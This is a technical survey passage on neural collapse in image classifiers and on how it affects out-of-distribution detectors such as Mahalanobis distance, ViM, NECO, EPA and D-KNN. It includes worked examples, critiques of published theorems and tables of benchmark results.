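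Noise in a network's features causes real information loss, because two features closer together than the scale of the noise become hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small networks to classify digits, with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit. The network with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 made 51 validation errors, against 50 without noise, so classification did not need variations much smaller than 0.1. The errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

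When collapse is incomplete, the feature still contains the information about an input, but at a small scale. Whether a detector can use that information depends on how the detector treats small variations.

### A worked example

Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs produces the feature vector $(a,\ 0.01b)$, where $a$ is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and $b$ is a property of the image that is unrelated to its class and follows a standard normal distribution within each class. The class means differ only in $a$, which is constant within each class, so NC1 is exactly 0. By this usual metric, the network has collapsed completely.

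Suppose a novel image has $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. Its feature is $(1,\ 0.05)$, only 0.05 from the cat mean, while the two class means are 2 apart. If the classifier weights align with the class means (NC3), they point along the first coordinate, so the image gets exactly the logits of a typical cat, and neither maximum softmax probability nor energy can detect it. But familiar cats have a standard deviation of 0.01 along the second coordinate, which puts the novel image 5 standard deviations from the cat mean. Mahalanobis distance detects the image easily because it divides by that spread.

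Many of the variances in a collapsed network are close to zero, so its covariance matrix is almost impossible to invert reliably. Implementations therefore often add a small constant to every variance, a step called covariance regularisation or shrinkage. In this example, adding 0.001 raises the variance along the second coordinate from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The standard deviation becomes 0.033, and the distance of the novel image falls from 5 to about 1.5.

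The smaller distance harms detection only when the score includes other coordinates that have not shrunk. Otherwise, the distances of familiar images shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Suppose a third coordinate follows a standard normal distribution for familiar and novel images alike. Without regularisation, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images lies at a squared distance of 6.0, and an image with $b=5$ has a squared distance of at least 25. With regularisation, the threshold is about 3.9 and the image's squared distance is 2.3 plus the square of its third coordinate, so about 80% of such images are accepted as familiar.

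Regularisation acts like noise of the same variance. If Gaussian noise with variance 0.001 is added to the second coordinate, the feature provides only $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.0001/0.001) \approx 0.07$ bits about $b$, compared with an infinite amount without noise.

The example assumes that the novel image has an unusual $b$, which collapse does not guarantee. It shows only that a small variation can be enough for detection if the network keeps that variation and the novel input differs in it.

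### What survives in a trained network

The small variations in real networks can contain a lot of information about an image's content. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters in a simplex arrangement, but within each cluster the two original classes still formed separate groups that stayed visibly distinct after 1,000 epochs.

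To measure how much had survived, they split each cluster into two groups with an algorithm that did not use the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the features to predict the ten groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure relied on knowing that each cluster held exactly two classes, and the reported accuracy is for the best matching between groups and class names.

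This looks inconsistent with the experiment of Hui and colleagues, in which fine-tuning from more collapsed networks gave lower accuracy on eight classes. But their network had only two labels, objects and animals, each covering several similar classes. The similarity of classes that share a label appears to matter. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on CIFAR-100's 20 official superclasses, each a group of five related classes, the features of bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, as did those of crabs and lobsters. Bus, pickup truck and train, which share a superclass with the two bikes, stayed apart from them. With random superclasses, the classes separated much better.

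The result on similar classes is discouraging for detecting near novel inputs, which resemble a known class. It is only indirect evidence, because the networks were trained on examples of every class in these experiments, though under coarse labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was stronger for some learning rates and weight decays than for others.

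### Where a novel input lands

Neural collapse does not determine whether the feature of a novel input, such as a photograph of an apple, lies on a class mean. If it does, every score computed only from the collapsed layer gives the input the same value as a perfectly typical member of that class, so no threshold can separate them. If the feature lies anywhere else, some score can in principle flag the input.

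A network with a single number as input can produce both outcomes. Let the inputs of class A lie between −3 and −2 and those of class B between 2 and 3, and let the feature be

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & x \le -1 \\ x & -1 < x < 1 \\ 1 & x \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

All familiar inputs, in training or not, have the feature −1 or 1, so collapse is complete. A novel input at 0 has the feature 0, halfway between the classes, and is easy to detect. A novel input at 10 has the feature 1, the same as class B, and is undetectable. If the function instead equals $x-2$ for inputs above 3, the training features and the training loss stay the same, but the feature of the input at 10 becomes 8, far from both classes.

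Mukhoti and colleagues warned about feature collapse, in which a novel input has the same feature as a familiar one. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) points out that detection is impossible in principle when familiar and novel points overlap in feature space. Feature collapse can occur without neural collapse. If one class lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the feature $h(x) = |x|$ keeps each class at its full width, but a novel input at −1.5 has the same feature as a familiar one at 1.5.

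Some authors define feature collapse more broadly, as any mapping of distinct inputs to identical features. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use this definition in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, and call neural collapse "closely related to but distinct from" feature collapse. Under the broad definition, complete neural collapse is a form of feature collapse because it maps two different dogs to the same point. Under the narrow definition, which is the one that matters for detection, neither implies the other.

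The usual remedy is to require that distances between inputs survive into the features. For any two inputs,

$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d$ measures meaningful difference between inputs and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The upper bound keeps the features from changing abruptly. The lower bound, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, keeps the network from merging distinct examples. Applied to every pair of inputs, it rules out complete neural collapse too, because two different dogs must then have different features. In practice researchers encourage the bounds with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value during training. This is the constraint that Mukhoti and colleagues combined with their density score.

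Jimenez and Katzfuss measured how spectral normalisation affects neural collapse. At each layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they computed the share of total feature variance that lies within classes, and treated a share below 0.2 as collapsed. Without normalisation, the share dropped below 0.2 well before the last layer, whereas with normalisation it did so only at the last layer, after the penultimate features. They proposed fitting the density score to an earlier, uncollapsed layer of an ordinary network, which avoids retraining.

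To test this, they used handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, as the familiar data and images of clothing as the novel inputs. With VGG-16, which lacks the residual connections that the theory behind spectral normalisation assumes, AUROC rose from 0.93 at the last layer to 1.0 at the earlier one. With ResNet-18 it was 0.99 at the last layer, and it stayed at 0.99 with spectral normalisation or at the earlier layer. They use the share of variance within classes as a proxy for feature collapse, but it seems a loose one, because it contains no information about novel inputs and their ResNet-18 detected the clothing well without either remedy.

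### Domain feature collapse

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the information-loss argument in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They consider training sets whose images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue or satellite photographs. Knowing that an image is a tissue slide helps to distinguish it from a house number, but not to tell one type of tissue from another, since every training image is a slide. They argue that supervised training must therefore discard information about the domain, and that detectors then fail on images that a person would easily reject.

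They state this as a theorem. The input consists of two statistically independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and $x_y$ alone determines the label. The domain label is the same for every training image. The representation $z$ is a deterministic function of the input, keeps all information about the label, and minimises the information bottleneck loss. Under these assumptions

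$$I(x_d;\, z) = 0 .$$

The proof compares all representations that keep the full information about the label. Because $z$ is a function of the input, $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$, the number of bits needed to describe $z$. The label term is the same for all these representations, so the best one has the smallest entropy. The smallest possible entropy is the information that the input holds about the label. A representation with that entropy contains nothing else, because including anything about $x_d$ would take extra bits or lose information about the class.

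The optimal representation in this proof is a function of the label alone, so in information-theoretic terms it is complete neural collapse and has the same limits.

First, networks minimise cross-entropy, usually with weight decay, rather than the information bottleneck loss. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the term $I(x;z)$ in that loss is infinite whatever the weights are, so minimising it is meaningless without noise or rounding. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

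The more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't constrain the features of inputs outside the training domain. Mutual information is an average over a distribution, and the theorem uses the training distribution, in which the domain never changes. A network could discard all variation among tissue slides and still give an image of a house number a feature far from those of every slide. Its features would satisfy $I(x_d; z)=0$ on the training distribution, and the detector would still work perfectly. The proof also excludes variables with zero entropy, and a constant domain label has zero entropy.

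To cover partial compression, Yang, Kar and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a variable from limited information. If half the inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, a detector's error rate must be at least 50% when the features hold no information about the domain, and at least 11% when they hold half a bit. This information is averaged over familiar and foreign inputs together, which is not the quantity that the theorem sets to zero. A low error rate proves that the features hold information about the domain, but a high one doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may use it poorly. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they did not measure the mutual information directly.

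### The benchmark and its numbers

Their benchmark, Domain Bench, has 11 single-domain datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, garbage, plant diseases, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they trained on two thirds of the classes and used the rest as novel inputs from the same domain. They repeated this with five random choices of classes. The novel inputs from other domains were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays and three sets of everyday photographs.

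The results below are FPR95 values for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for 300 epochs on each dataset. They are averaged over ten datasets, excluding the rocks. The evaluation used the software of Zhang and colleagues, so the values presumably follow its convention of treating novel inputs as the positive class. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training features.

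| Detector | Held-out classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The softmax and energy scores do badly on images from other domains, which should be easy to detect. But the first four rows all use the same fine-tuned networks, and Mahalanobis distance makes less than half as many errors as maximum softmax. On kidney tissue the gap is far larger, 3.8% for Mahalanobis distance against 76.6% for maximum softmax. By the logic of Fano's inequality, errors this low mean that the features hold information about the domain. A DINOv2 network fine-tuned on colon tissue is an even clearer case, with a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 0.3%. The fine-tuned networks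 kept this information in directions that have little effect on the logits, as in the example with $0.01b$.

The paper's headline figure also needs correcting. The abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for models trained on medical images when the novel inputs are handwritten digits. In the detailed results for colon tissue, maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 38.2% on digits, and 53.0% is its average over all the other domains. The paper also cites 41.0% for chest X-rays against colon tissue as evidence that inputs from nearby domains are hard to detect, but that figure is for ReAct, a detector that clips large activations before computing the logits. Maximum softmax had 3.3% on the same X-rays.

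The proposed remedy, domain filtering, adds a second network, DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on a wide variety of images and whose weights stay frozen. The filter computes the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image in DINOv2's feature space, and rejects the image if the distance exceeds the 99th percentile of that distance among training images. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network then checks the images that pass. In the table, the two-stage method combines DINOv2's strong results on other domains with the fine-tuned network's better results on held-out classes.

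By design, the filter rejects about 1% of familiar images. It also depends on a training set without outliers. The rock dataset includes a marble countertop and photographs of whole rock formations, which raised the threshold so much that FPR95 was still 52.5% with the filter. Lowering the threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile cut FPR95 to 27.9%.

The filter's success is weak evidence for the theory, although Yang, Kar and colleagues treat it as strong. A richer feature space would help whether the fine-tuned network had lost the domain information or had only made it hard to use. The filter does show that the information is easy to get from other features, which is useful to anyone building a detector for a narrow domain.

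### A geometric version of the claim

The same group later restated the problem geometrically. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) claims that single-domain training concentrates the features in the class subspace and suppresses the directions in which a change of domain would show. This claim can be true even if no information is lost, and it is easier to test.

The effective rank of a network's features is roughly the number of directions that carry most of their variance. In ResNet-50 networks with 2,048-dimensional features, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes on six of eight datasets. On the other two, it was about 13 times the number of classes for garbage and 62 times for rocks, whose classes contain very varied images.

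The paper also explains how regularisation limits Mahalanobis distance. With regularisation constant $\lambda$, the directions outside the class subspace can add at most the squared distance along them, divided by $\lambda$, to the score. In the example with $b=5$ this limit is $0.05^2/0.001 = 2.5$, compared with 25 without regularisation. If familiar and novel features both have almost no length outside the class subspace, the regularised score cannot use those directions to separate them. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) similarly attributes detectors' failure to detect simple geometric structures to the concentration of variance under neural collapse.

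The condition about novel features is the doubtful one. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that in 38 of 40 training runs, the features of novel inputs had more length outside the class subspace, on average, than those of familiar inputs. This shows that the signal usually survives in weakened form, though a difference in averages does not show how well the two groups separate. Their remedy, teacher-guided training, strengthens the signal by having the network imitate part of DINOv2's features while it learns the classes.

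The two papers' results also conflict on how closely collapse is linked to detection failure. Rocks were among the worst datasets in Domain Bench, with an FPR95 on other domains of 71.8% for maximum softmax and 44.2% for Mahalanobis distance, even though the rock networks have by far the highest effective rank and so should be the easiest to use for detection. Among the datasets that the 2025 paper highlights, kidney tissue had the best Mahalanobis result and food had the worst, at 52.1%, yet both are among the six datasets with strong concentration. The training recipes may differ between the papers, but low effective rank alone does not explain which datasets are hard.

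## Detecting novelty by direction: the subspace of the class means

If a ResNet-18 collapses completely on CIFAR-10, its training features vary along at most nine of the 512 directions in feature space. The feature of a novel image can also vary along the other directions, so a detector can look for novelty by measuring how much of a feature lies outside those nine.

Any feature $h$ splits into a part inside the class subspace and a part in the residual subspace, at right angles to each other:

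$$\|h\|^2 = \|h_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|h_{\text{out}}\|^2 .$$

A detector can use the residual length $\|h_{\text{out}}\|$, or the share $\|h_{\text{in}}\|/\|h\|$, which is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace. A feature with length 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it has a total length of 5 and a share of 0.6. Doubling the feature doubles the residual length but leaves the share unchanged.

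A fully collapsed familiar feature, measured from the global mean, has a share of 1. A random direction in 512 dimensions has on average 9/512, or 1.8%, of its squared length in the class subspace, so its share is about 0.13. Novel features are not random, because the network applies the same learned filters to every image, so the gap between familiar and novel shares is usually much smaller.

### The null space and the residual: NuSA and ViM

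With ten class weight vectors in 512 dimensions, the null space of the last layer, which is at right angles to all of them, has at least 502 dimensions. A feature can move within this space without changing any logit, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed NuSA, a score that measures the share of a feature that lies in the span of the weight vectors. In a fully collapsed network, the weight vectors are parallel to the centred class means (NC3), so this span is the class subspace.

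Cook and colleagues tested NuSA by hiding some CIFAR-10 classes and treating them as novel. They took features from a WideResNet (a wide variant of ResNet) and trained a small network on them to recognise the remaining classes. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA outperformed several dedicated outlier detectors but not the nearest-neighbour distance or two other methods based on nearby points. This is weak evidence, because the WideResNet had learned from all ten classes, including the supposedly unknown ones. The training procedure is also puzzling, because they added the share to the training loss, which pushes the share down for familiar inputs, while their test rule treats a low share as a sign of novelty.

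Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the NuSA score to an ordinary network without any extra training. On BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 95.50% against texture images, compared with 86.92% for the best score based only on logits or probabilities. They then replaced the span of the weights with a subspace estimated from the training features. Their method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), has four steps.

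1. Shift the origin of feature space to $o = -(W^\top)^{+}b$, where the columns of $W$ are the class weights, so that the biases drop out of the logits.
2. Find the $D$ directions in which the shifted training features have the most energy (their mean squared length along a direction). The residual $r$ of an input is the part of its shifted feature outside these directions.
3. Compute a scale $\alpha$, the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length.
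4. Treat $\alpha\|r\|$ as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and use its softmax probability as the score.

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

$$\alpha\|r\| - \log\sum_c e^{z_c},$$

the scaled residual length minus the energy score, where higher means more novel. For example, suppose that training images have an average largest logit of 20 and an average residual length of 5, so $\alpha$ is 4. A typical familiar image then scores about $4 \times 5 - 20 = 0$. A novel image with the same logits but a residual of length 8 scores 12, although energy alone would rank the two images equally.

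The BiT results depended strongly on the length of the novel images' residuals. Texture images had an average residual length of 8.16, and residual length alone detected them with an AUROC of 97.66%. Photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist averaged only 4.65, and the AUROC fell to 76.76%, below the softmax baseline's 87.92%. Adding the energy term raised the AUROC on these photographs to 89.30%. Over four novel datasets, ViM averaged 90.91%, against 86.62% for the next best method, Mahalanobis distance. Wang and colleagues list small residuals as a limitation of their method.

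Feature dimension is another constraint. ViT-B/16 has 768 feature dimensions, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the class weights can span the whole space and leave no null space. For this model, Wang and colleagues kept the 512 leading directions. These are the directions in which the features of familiar inputs have the largest components, and they may have little to do with a simplex of class means.

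### NC5: novel inputs at right angles to the classes

Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed that training itself creates the separation on which these scores rely. Their property NC5 states that, as training proceeds, the mean feature of a novel dataset becomes orthogonal to the mean of every familiar class:

$$\frac{\langle \mu_c,\ \mu_{\text{OOD}}\rangle}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|} \to 0 \quad \text{for every class } c .$$

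To test it, they tracked the absolute value of this cosine, averaged over the classes, during training. They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and fine-tuned a ViT for 6,000 steps, both on CIFAR-10, and used CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers as novel data. The average cosine fell to low values in every case, lower for the ViT than for the ResNet-18. It behaved similarly when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. For a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet, it started at 0.2 or less, which they attribute to pretraining, and then declined slightly.

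A low cosine is not very surprising, at least for the ViT, because two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude around 0.04. The decline during training is better evidence than the final value, but it shows only that two averages have become unrelated.

*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) used the same measure and detector on networks trained at different softmax temperatures. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax. The paper reports that temperature controls a trade-off, in which networks that generalise better to novel data are worse at detecting it.

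### The NECO score

The detector built on NC5, called NECO, is short.

1. Run the training images through the network and use principal component analysis to find the $d$ directions in which their features vary most. Let $P$ be the projection onto them.
2. For a new input, compute the share
$$\text{NECO}(x) = \frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}.$$
3. Multiply the share by the input's largest logit.
4. Accept the input as familiar if the product exceeds a threshold.

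Step 3 adds information about the classes, which the share lacks. An input with a share of 0.8 scores 9.6 if its largest logit is 12 and 4.8 if its largest logit is 6. Ben Ammar and colleagues justify the step by citing the scale of transformer features and the fact that class means cannot spread out fully when a network has fewer feature dimensions than classes.

They also state a theorem that if a network satisfies NC1, NC2 and NC5, then for some $d$ much smaller than the feature dimension, the mean feature of the novel inputs has a share of 0, and every familiar input with a nonzero feature has a share above 0.

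The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Under complete collapse, familiar features coincide with their class means, so a suitable set of leading directions spans the same space as the class means. A vector orthogonal to every class mean is orthogonal to that space, so its projection is zero. The published proof instead uses a lemma that projecting onto the leading directions keeps orthogonal vectors orthogonal. The result holds without this lemma, which fails whenever the projection discards dimensions. For example, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but both project to 1 on the first axis.

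### The mean is not the input

The theorem concerns only the average novel feature, but a detector scores each input separately. Suppose the first coordinate is the class direction and the second is a residual direction. Two novel inputs with features $(5, 1)$ and $(-5, 1)$ have a mean feature of $(0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the class direction. Yet each input has a share of $5/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.98$ and looks almost perfectly familiar. The theorem also assumes collapse on the familiar test images, but Hui and colleagues found that test features do not collapse.

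Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the mean and the individual inputs. They conjecture that novel inputs form their own cluster, at right angles to the familiar classes. The first of their two kinds of evidence is a set of plots in which the novel features lie near the origin along the two leading principal directions of a ViT trained on CIFAR-10. These plots cover two of the nine directions that separate the classes, so a novel input could still have a large component along the other seven.

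They also computed the NC1 metric on the novel datasets, using the novel classes' own means, and found that it stayed high or increased. They interpret this as the novel classes merging into a single cluster. A high NC1 value does mean that the novel classes overlap, but not that the merged cluster is tight. The value would be just as high for a wide cloud, whose mean is a poor predictor of individual inputs.

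### Orthogonality when features cannot be negative

The cancellation in the $(5,1)$ and $(-5,1)$ example requires features with negative entries. In a standard ResNet, the last operations before the linear layer are a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an average over image positions, so the features are never negative.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that, for two-layer networks and well-separated classes, the class means become orthogonal to each other and form a simplex ETF after their global mean is subtracted. For example, the means of three classes could be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Subtracting $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ gives three vectors with pairwise cosines of $-\tfrac12$, as NC2 requires.

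Non-negative features also make NC5 a much stronger condition. The inner product of a class mean and the novel mean is a sum of terms that are all zero or positive, so it is zero only if every term is. If a feature coordinate is active on average for some familiar class, its average over the novel inputs must be zero, and so must its value for each novel input. Exact NC5 would therefore hold for each input and close the gap in the theorem, but it would require novel images to activate none of the features that are active for any familiar class. If dogs were a familiar class and wolves a novel one, no photograph of a wolf could activate a feature that is active for dogs.

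The softmax baseline would also detect such an input easily. The input's feature is orthogonal to every class mean and so, by NC3, to every weight vector. Its logits therefore equal the biases, which are all the same at the collapsed minimum, so its softmax probabilities are uniform. Direction helps only in the less ideal case where an input resembles a class closely enough to get a confident prediction but also has a large component outside the class subspace. This case motivated NuSA, and it does not require NC5.

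*BootOOD* (2025) calls the assumption of angular separation in NECO and similar methods strong, and uses feature length instead. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) trains networks to place novel features outside the class subspace. It notes that this geometry depends on having enough feature dimensions and on collapse, which can fail when some classes have far more examples than others.

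### NECO's results

On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, NECO had the best average among the 14 scores that Ben Ammar and colleagues compared. Its FPR95 over five novel datasets was 27.51%, against 29.46% for ViM. The margin is small, and ViM was better on iNaturalist (2.00% against 3.26%). The ViT had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more classes, so some of the "novel" content was probably not new to the network.

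The results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR data are more informative about collapse. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of familiar and novel datasets.

| Familiar → novel | Maximum softmax | Residual length | ViM | NuSA | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 85.07% | 76.06% | 85.11% | 85.65% | 86.61% |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 92.14% | 90.21% | 94.87% | 95.77% | 95.92% |
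| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 75.35% | 45.99% | 67.61% | 70.32% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 77.30% | 72.52% | 86.13% | 88.44% | 88.57% |

Direction helps a great deal when the novel images are house numbers, but little or not at all when they are photographs similar to the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, NECO is about five points worse than the softmax baseline, and the residual length alone performs worse than chance.

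This failure may occur because CIFAR-100 has classes similar to CIFAR-10's, such as wolves, foxes and pickup trucks. A network plausibly uses the same features for a dog as for a wolf, in which case a large part of the dog's feature would lie inside the class subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues instead explain the failure by saying that CIFAR-100 includes all of CIFAR-10's classes, but it has no class for dogs, cats or airplanes, for example.

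NuSA and NECO are within one point of each other in every row. This is expected under neural collapse, because the span of the weights and the leading directions of the training features should coincide. On these networks, NECO therefore adds little to the 2020 NuSA score.

Ben Ammar and colleagues report one result that is hard to reconcile with the others. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 without pretraining reached only 72.07% accuracy but had an AUROC of 95.96% for detecting CIFAR-100 images as novel. The ResNet-18 reached 95.46% accuracy, but its AUROC was 86.61%.

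Much of NECO's performance on ImageNet comes from scaling by the largest logit, as measured by average FPR95 over the same five novel datasets.

| Network | Largest logit alone | Share alone | Product (NECO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.13% | 33.77% | 27.51% |
| SwinV2 | 67.18% | 62.38% | 59.19% |
| DeiT | 67.52% | 88.76% | 63.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15% | 84.83% | 71.36% |

The product beats both of its factors on all four networks, so the direction of a feature contains information that the largest logit lacks. But the share alone beats the largest logit only on SwinV2. On DeiT, a transformer trained partly to imitate another network, the share performs close to chance. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training may hinder collapse, but they did not test this.

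The choice of $d$ is also a problem, because for each network they picked the value that gave the lowest FPR95 on each novel test set separately. A user cannot do this without knowing what novel inputs will arrive. They report that a single $d$ per network also works well, and suggest choosing it so that the leading directions explain at least 90% of the variance of the training features. They tuned some of the competing methods in similar ways, so the comparison may still be fair, but all the figures are probably optimistic.

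The selected values of $d$ are also much larger than collapse predicts. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best $d$ was 130 against CIFAR-100 and 250 against house numbers, whereas collapse predicts 9. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, it was 470 out of 512. At that setting, the share mostly measures how much of a feature lies in the 42 directions that familiar features use least. Those directions may well be useful for detection, but using them this way is very different from projecting onto a simplex of class means.

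### Angle and entropy: EPA

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, start from neural collapse and arrive at a close relative of NECO. They shift the origin to the same point $o$ as ViM, compute the angle $\theta$ between a feature and the leading $D$ directions, which is the arccosine of the share, and add the entropy $H$ of the softmax probabilities:

$$\text{EPA}(x) = \beta\,\theta(x) + H(x), \qquad \beta = \frac{\max H}{\min \theta},$$

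where the maximum and minimum run over a sample of training images. A higher value means more novel. Entropy plays the role of NECO's largest logit, as a measure of how clearly the network assigns the input to one class.

They tested EPA on three ImageNet networks (RepVGG, ResNet-50d and Swin) with four novel datasets. On average, the angle alone had an FPR95 of 39.34%, entropy alone 57.55%, and the combination 31.87%. EPA had a clearly lower FPR95 than ViM on each network, for example 40.34% compared with 52.61% on ResNet-50d. But on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because they fool detectors, the nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than EPA on both convolutional networks. The comparison did not include NECO.

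Using the global mean as the origin instead of $o$ raised the average FPR95 to 39.91%. Under complete collapse, the biases are equal and the weight vectors sum to zero, so the formula for $o$ gives zero and the features do not shift. All familiar features then share the global mean as a common component, which lies inside the leading subspace and reduces their angles to it.

In the same limit, where the training features lie exactly in the subspace, the smallest angle is zero and the weight $\beta$ is infinite, so entropy no longer matters. Real networks are far enough from complete collapse to avoid this, but $\beta$ still depends on the single training image with the smallest angle.

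### Does the class subspace drown out the rest?

Ningkang Peng and colleagues argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that if nearly all the variance of a network's features lies in a few directions, a score that treats all directions alike may overlook a small but informative deviation in the others. They report that detectors that handle difficult novel photographs can fail on handwritten digits and sensor noise, and they blame the dominance of the principal subspace, which they call semantic hegemony. They measure this dominance by the ratio of the variance in the leading $d$ directions to the variance in the rest. For a WideResNet, the ratio was 28 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on CIFAR-100, so the leading directions held about 96.6% and 99.8% of the variance.

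They argue that a detector using the distance to the nearest training features will miss a novel feature that equals a familiar one plus a small residual deviation, because the deviation is tiny compared with the feature itself. But whether the deviation is detectable depends on how far apart familiar features of the same class normally are, not on the length of the feature. If neighbours are typically 0.5 apart within the leading directions, a residual deviation of 0.1 increases the distance only to $\sqrt{0.25+0.01} \approx 0.51$, and the detector misses it. If the class has collapsed and neighbours are 0.01 apart, the same deviation gives a distance of about 0.1, ten times the normal one. This masking comes from the spread that remains within classes, so it is a symptom of incomplete collapse. A high variance ratio can arise from large distances between classes, which do not affect the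 distance to a neighbour of the same class.

Their detector, D-KNN, separates the two subspaces and gives each its own scale. It rescales every feature to length one, subtracts the mean, and splits the result into a principal and a residual part. It then adds the mean back to each part and rescales again. Adding the mean back keeps the second rescaling from erasing the size of the residual, because a larger residual tilts the vector further from the mean. For each part, the detector computes the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature, subtracts the average of this distance over the training images and divides by its standard deviation. The final score is the average of the two standardised distances. If the residual distances of training images average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a novel image at 0.05 scores 6 in the residual part, even if distances in the principal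 part are much larger.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection risk vanishes as the standard deviation of the familiar scores goes to zero. The proof assumes that novel inputs score higher on average than familiar ones by a fixed amount, which is most of what a detector has to achieve. It bounds only the share of familiar inputs above the threshold. Like NECO's theorem, it implies nothing about individual novel inputs, many of which could score low while the average stays high.

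Handwritten digits are the central example. The table gives the FPR95 on MNIST for three networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbours | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.01% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet | 62.9% | 98.6% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 19.1% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 83.5% | 54.9% |

The abstract's main result is the drop from 31.3% to 2.3% on the WideResNet, but energy makes almost no errors on the same network. On the DenseNet, ordinary nearest neighbours detects digits well and D-KNN does slightly worse. The results also fit the diagnosis poorly. Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both sensitive to the residual directions, so both should detect digits well if digits had unusually large residuals, but they fail almost completely on two of the three networks. Digits may well produce unusually small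 residuals on those two networks, which would explain why rescaling features to length one helps.

D-KNN's averages over seven novel datasets are more persuasive. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 36.8% for nearest neighbours to 26.7%, the lowest of the 11 methods. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 30.3% to 17.5%, but ViM was close behind at 18.4%. For detecting CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise, the abstract reports an AUROC of 94.9%, up from 79.7% for the softmax baseline, but nearest neighbours had 93.4%. These noisy images still show familiar classes, so they would not count as novel in most benchmarks.

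On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, D-KNN had a slightly worse average FPR95 than the activation-clipping detector ReAct (54.6% against 53.6%) but a slightly better AUROC (85.2% against 84.0%). In the same comparison, NECO had an FPR95 of 68.8% and an AUROC of 75.0%, about level with the softmax baseline's 70.4% and 75.4%. NECO detected textures very well, with an FPR95 of 17.5%, but its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 83.5%, much worse than the softmax baseline's 53.9%.

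## Detecting novelty by closeness and length: class means and feature norms

A feature can lie entirely inside the class subspace and still be far from every class. With three classes, the centred class means are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a novel feature lies in that plane and points midway between two of the arrows, the share of its length in the plane is 1, the highest possible, which would indicate a familiar input. But its angle with the nearest arrow is 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, while a collapsed familiar feature has a cosine of 1.

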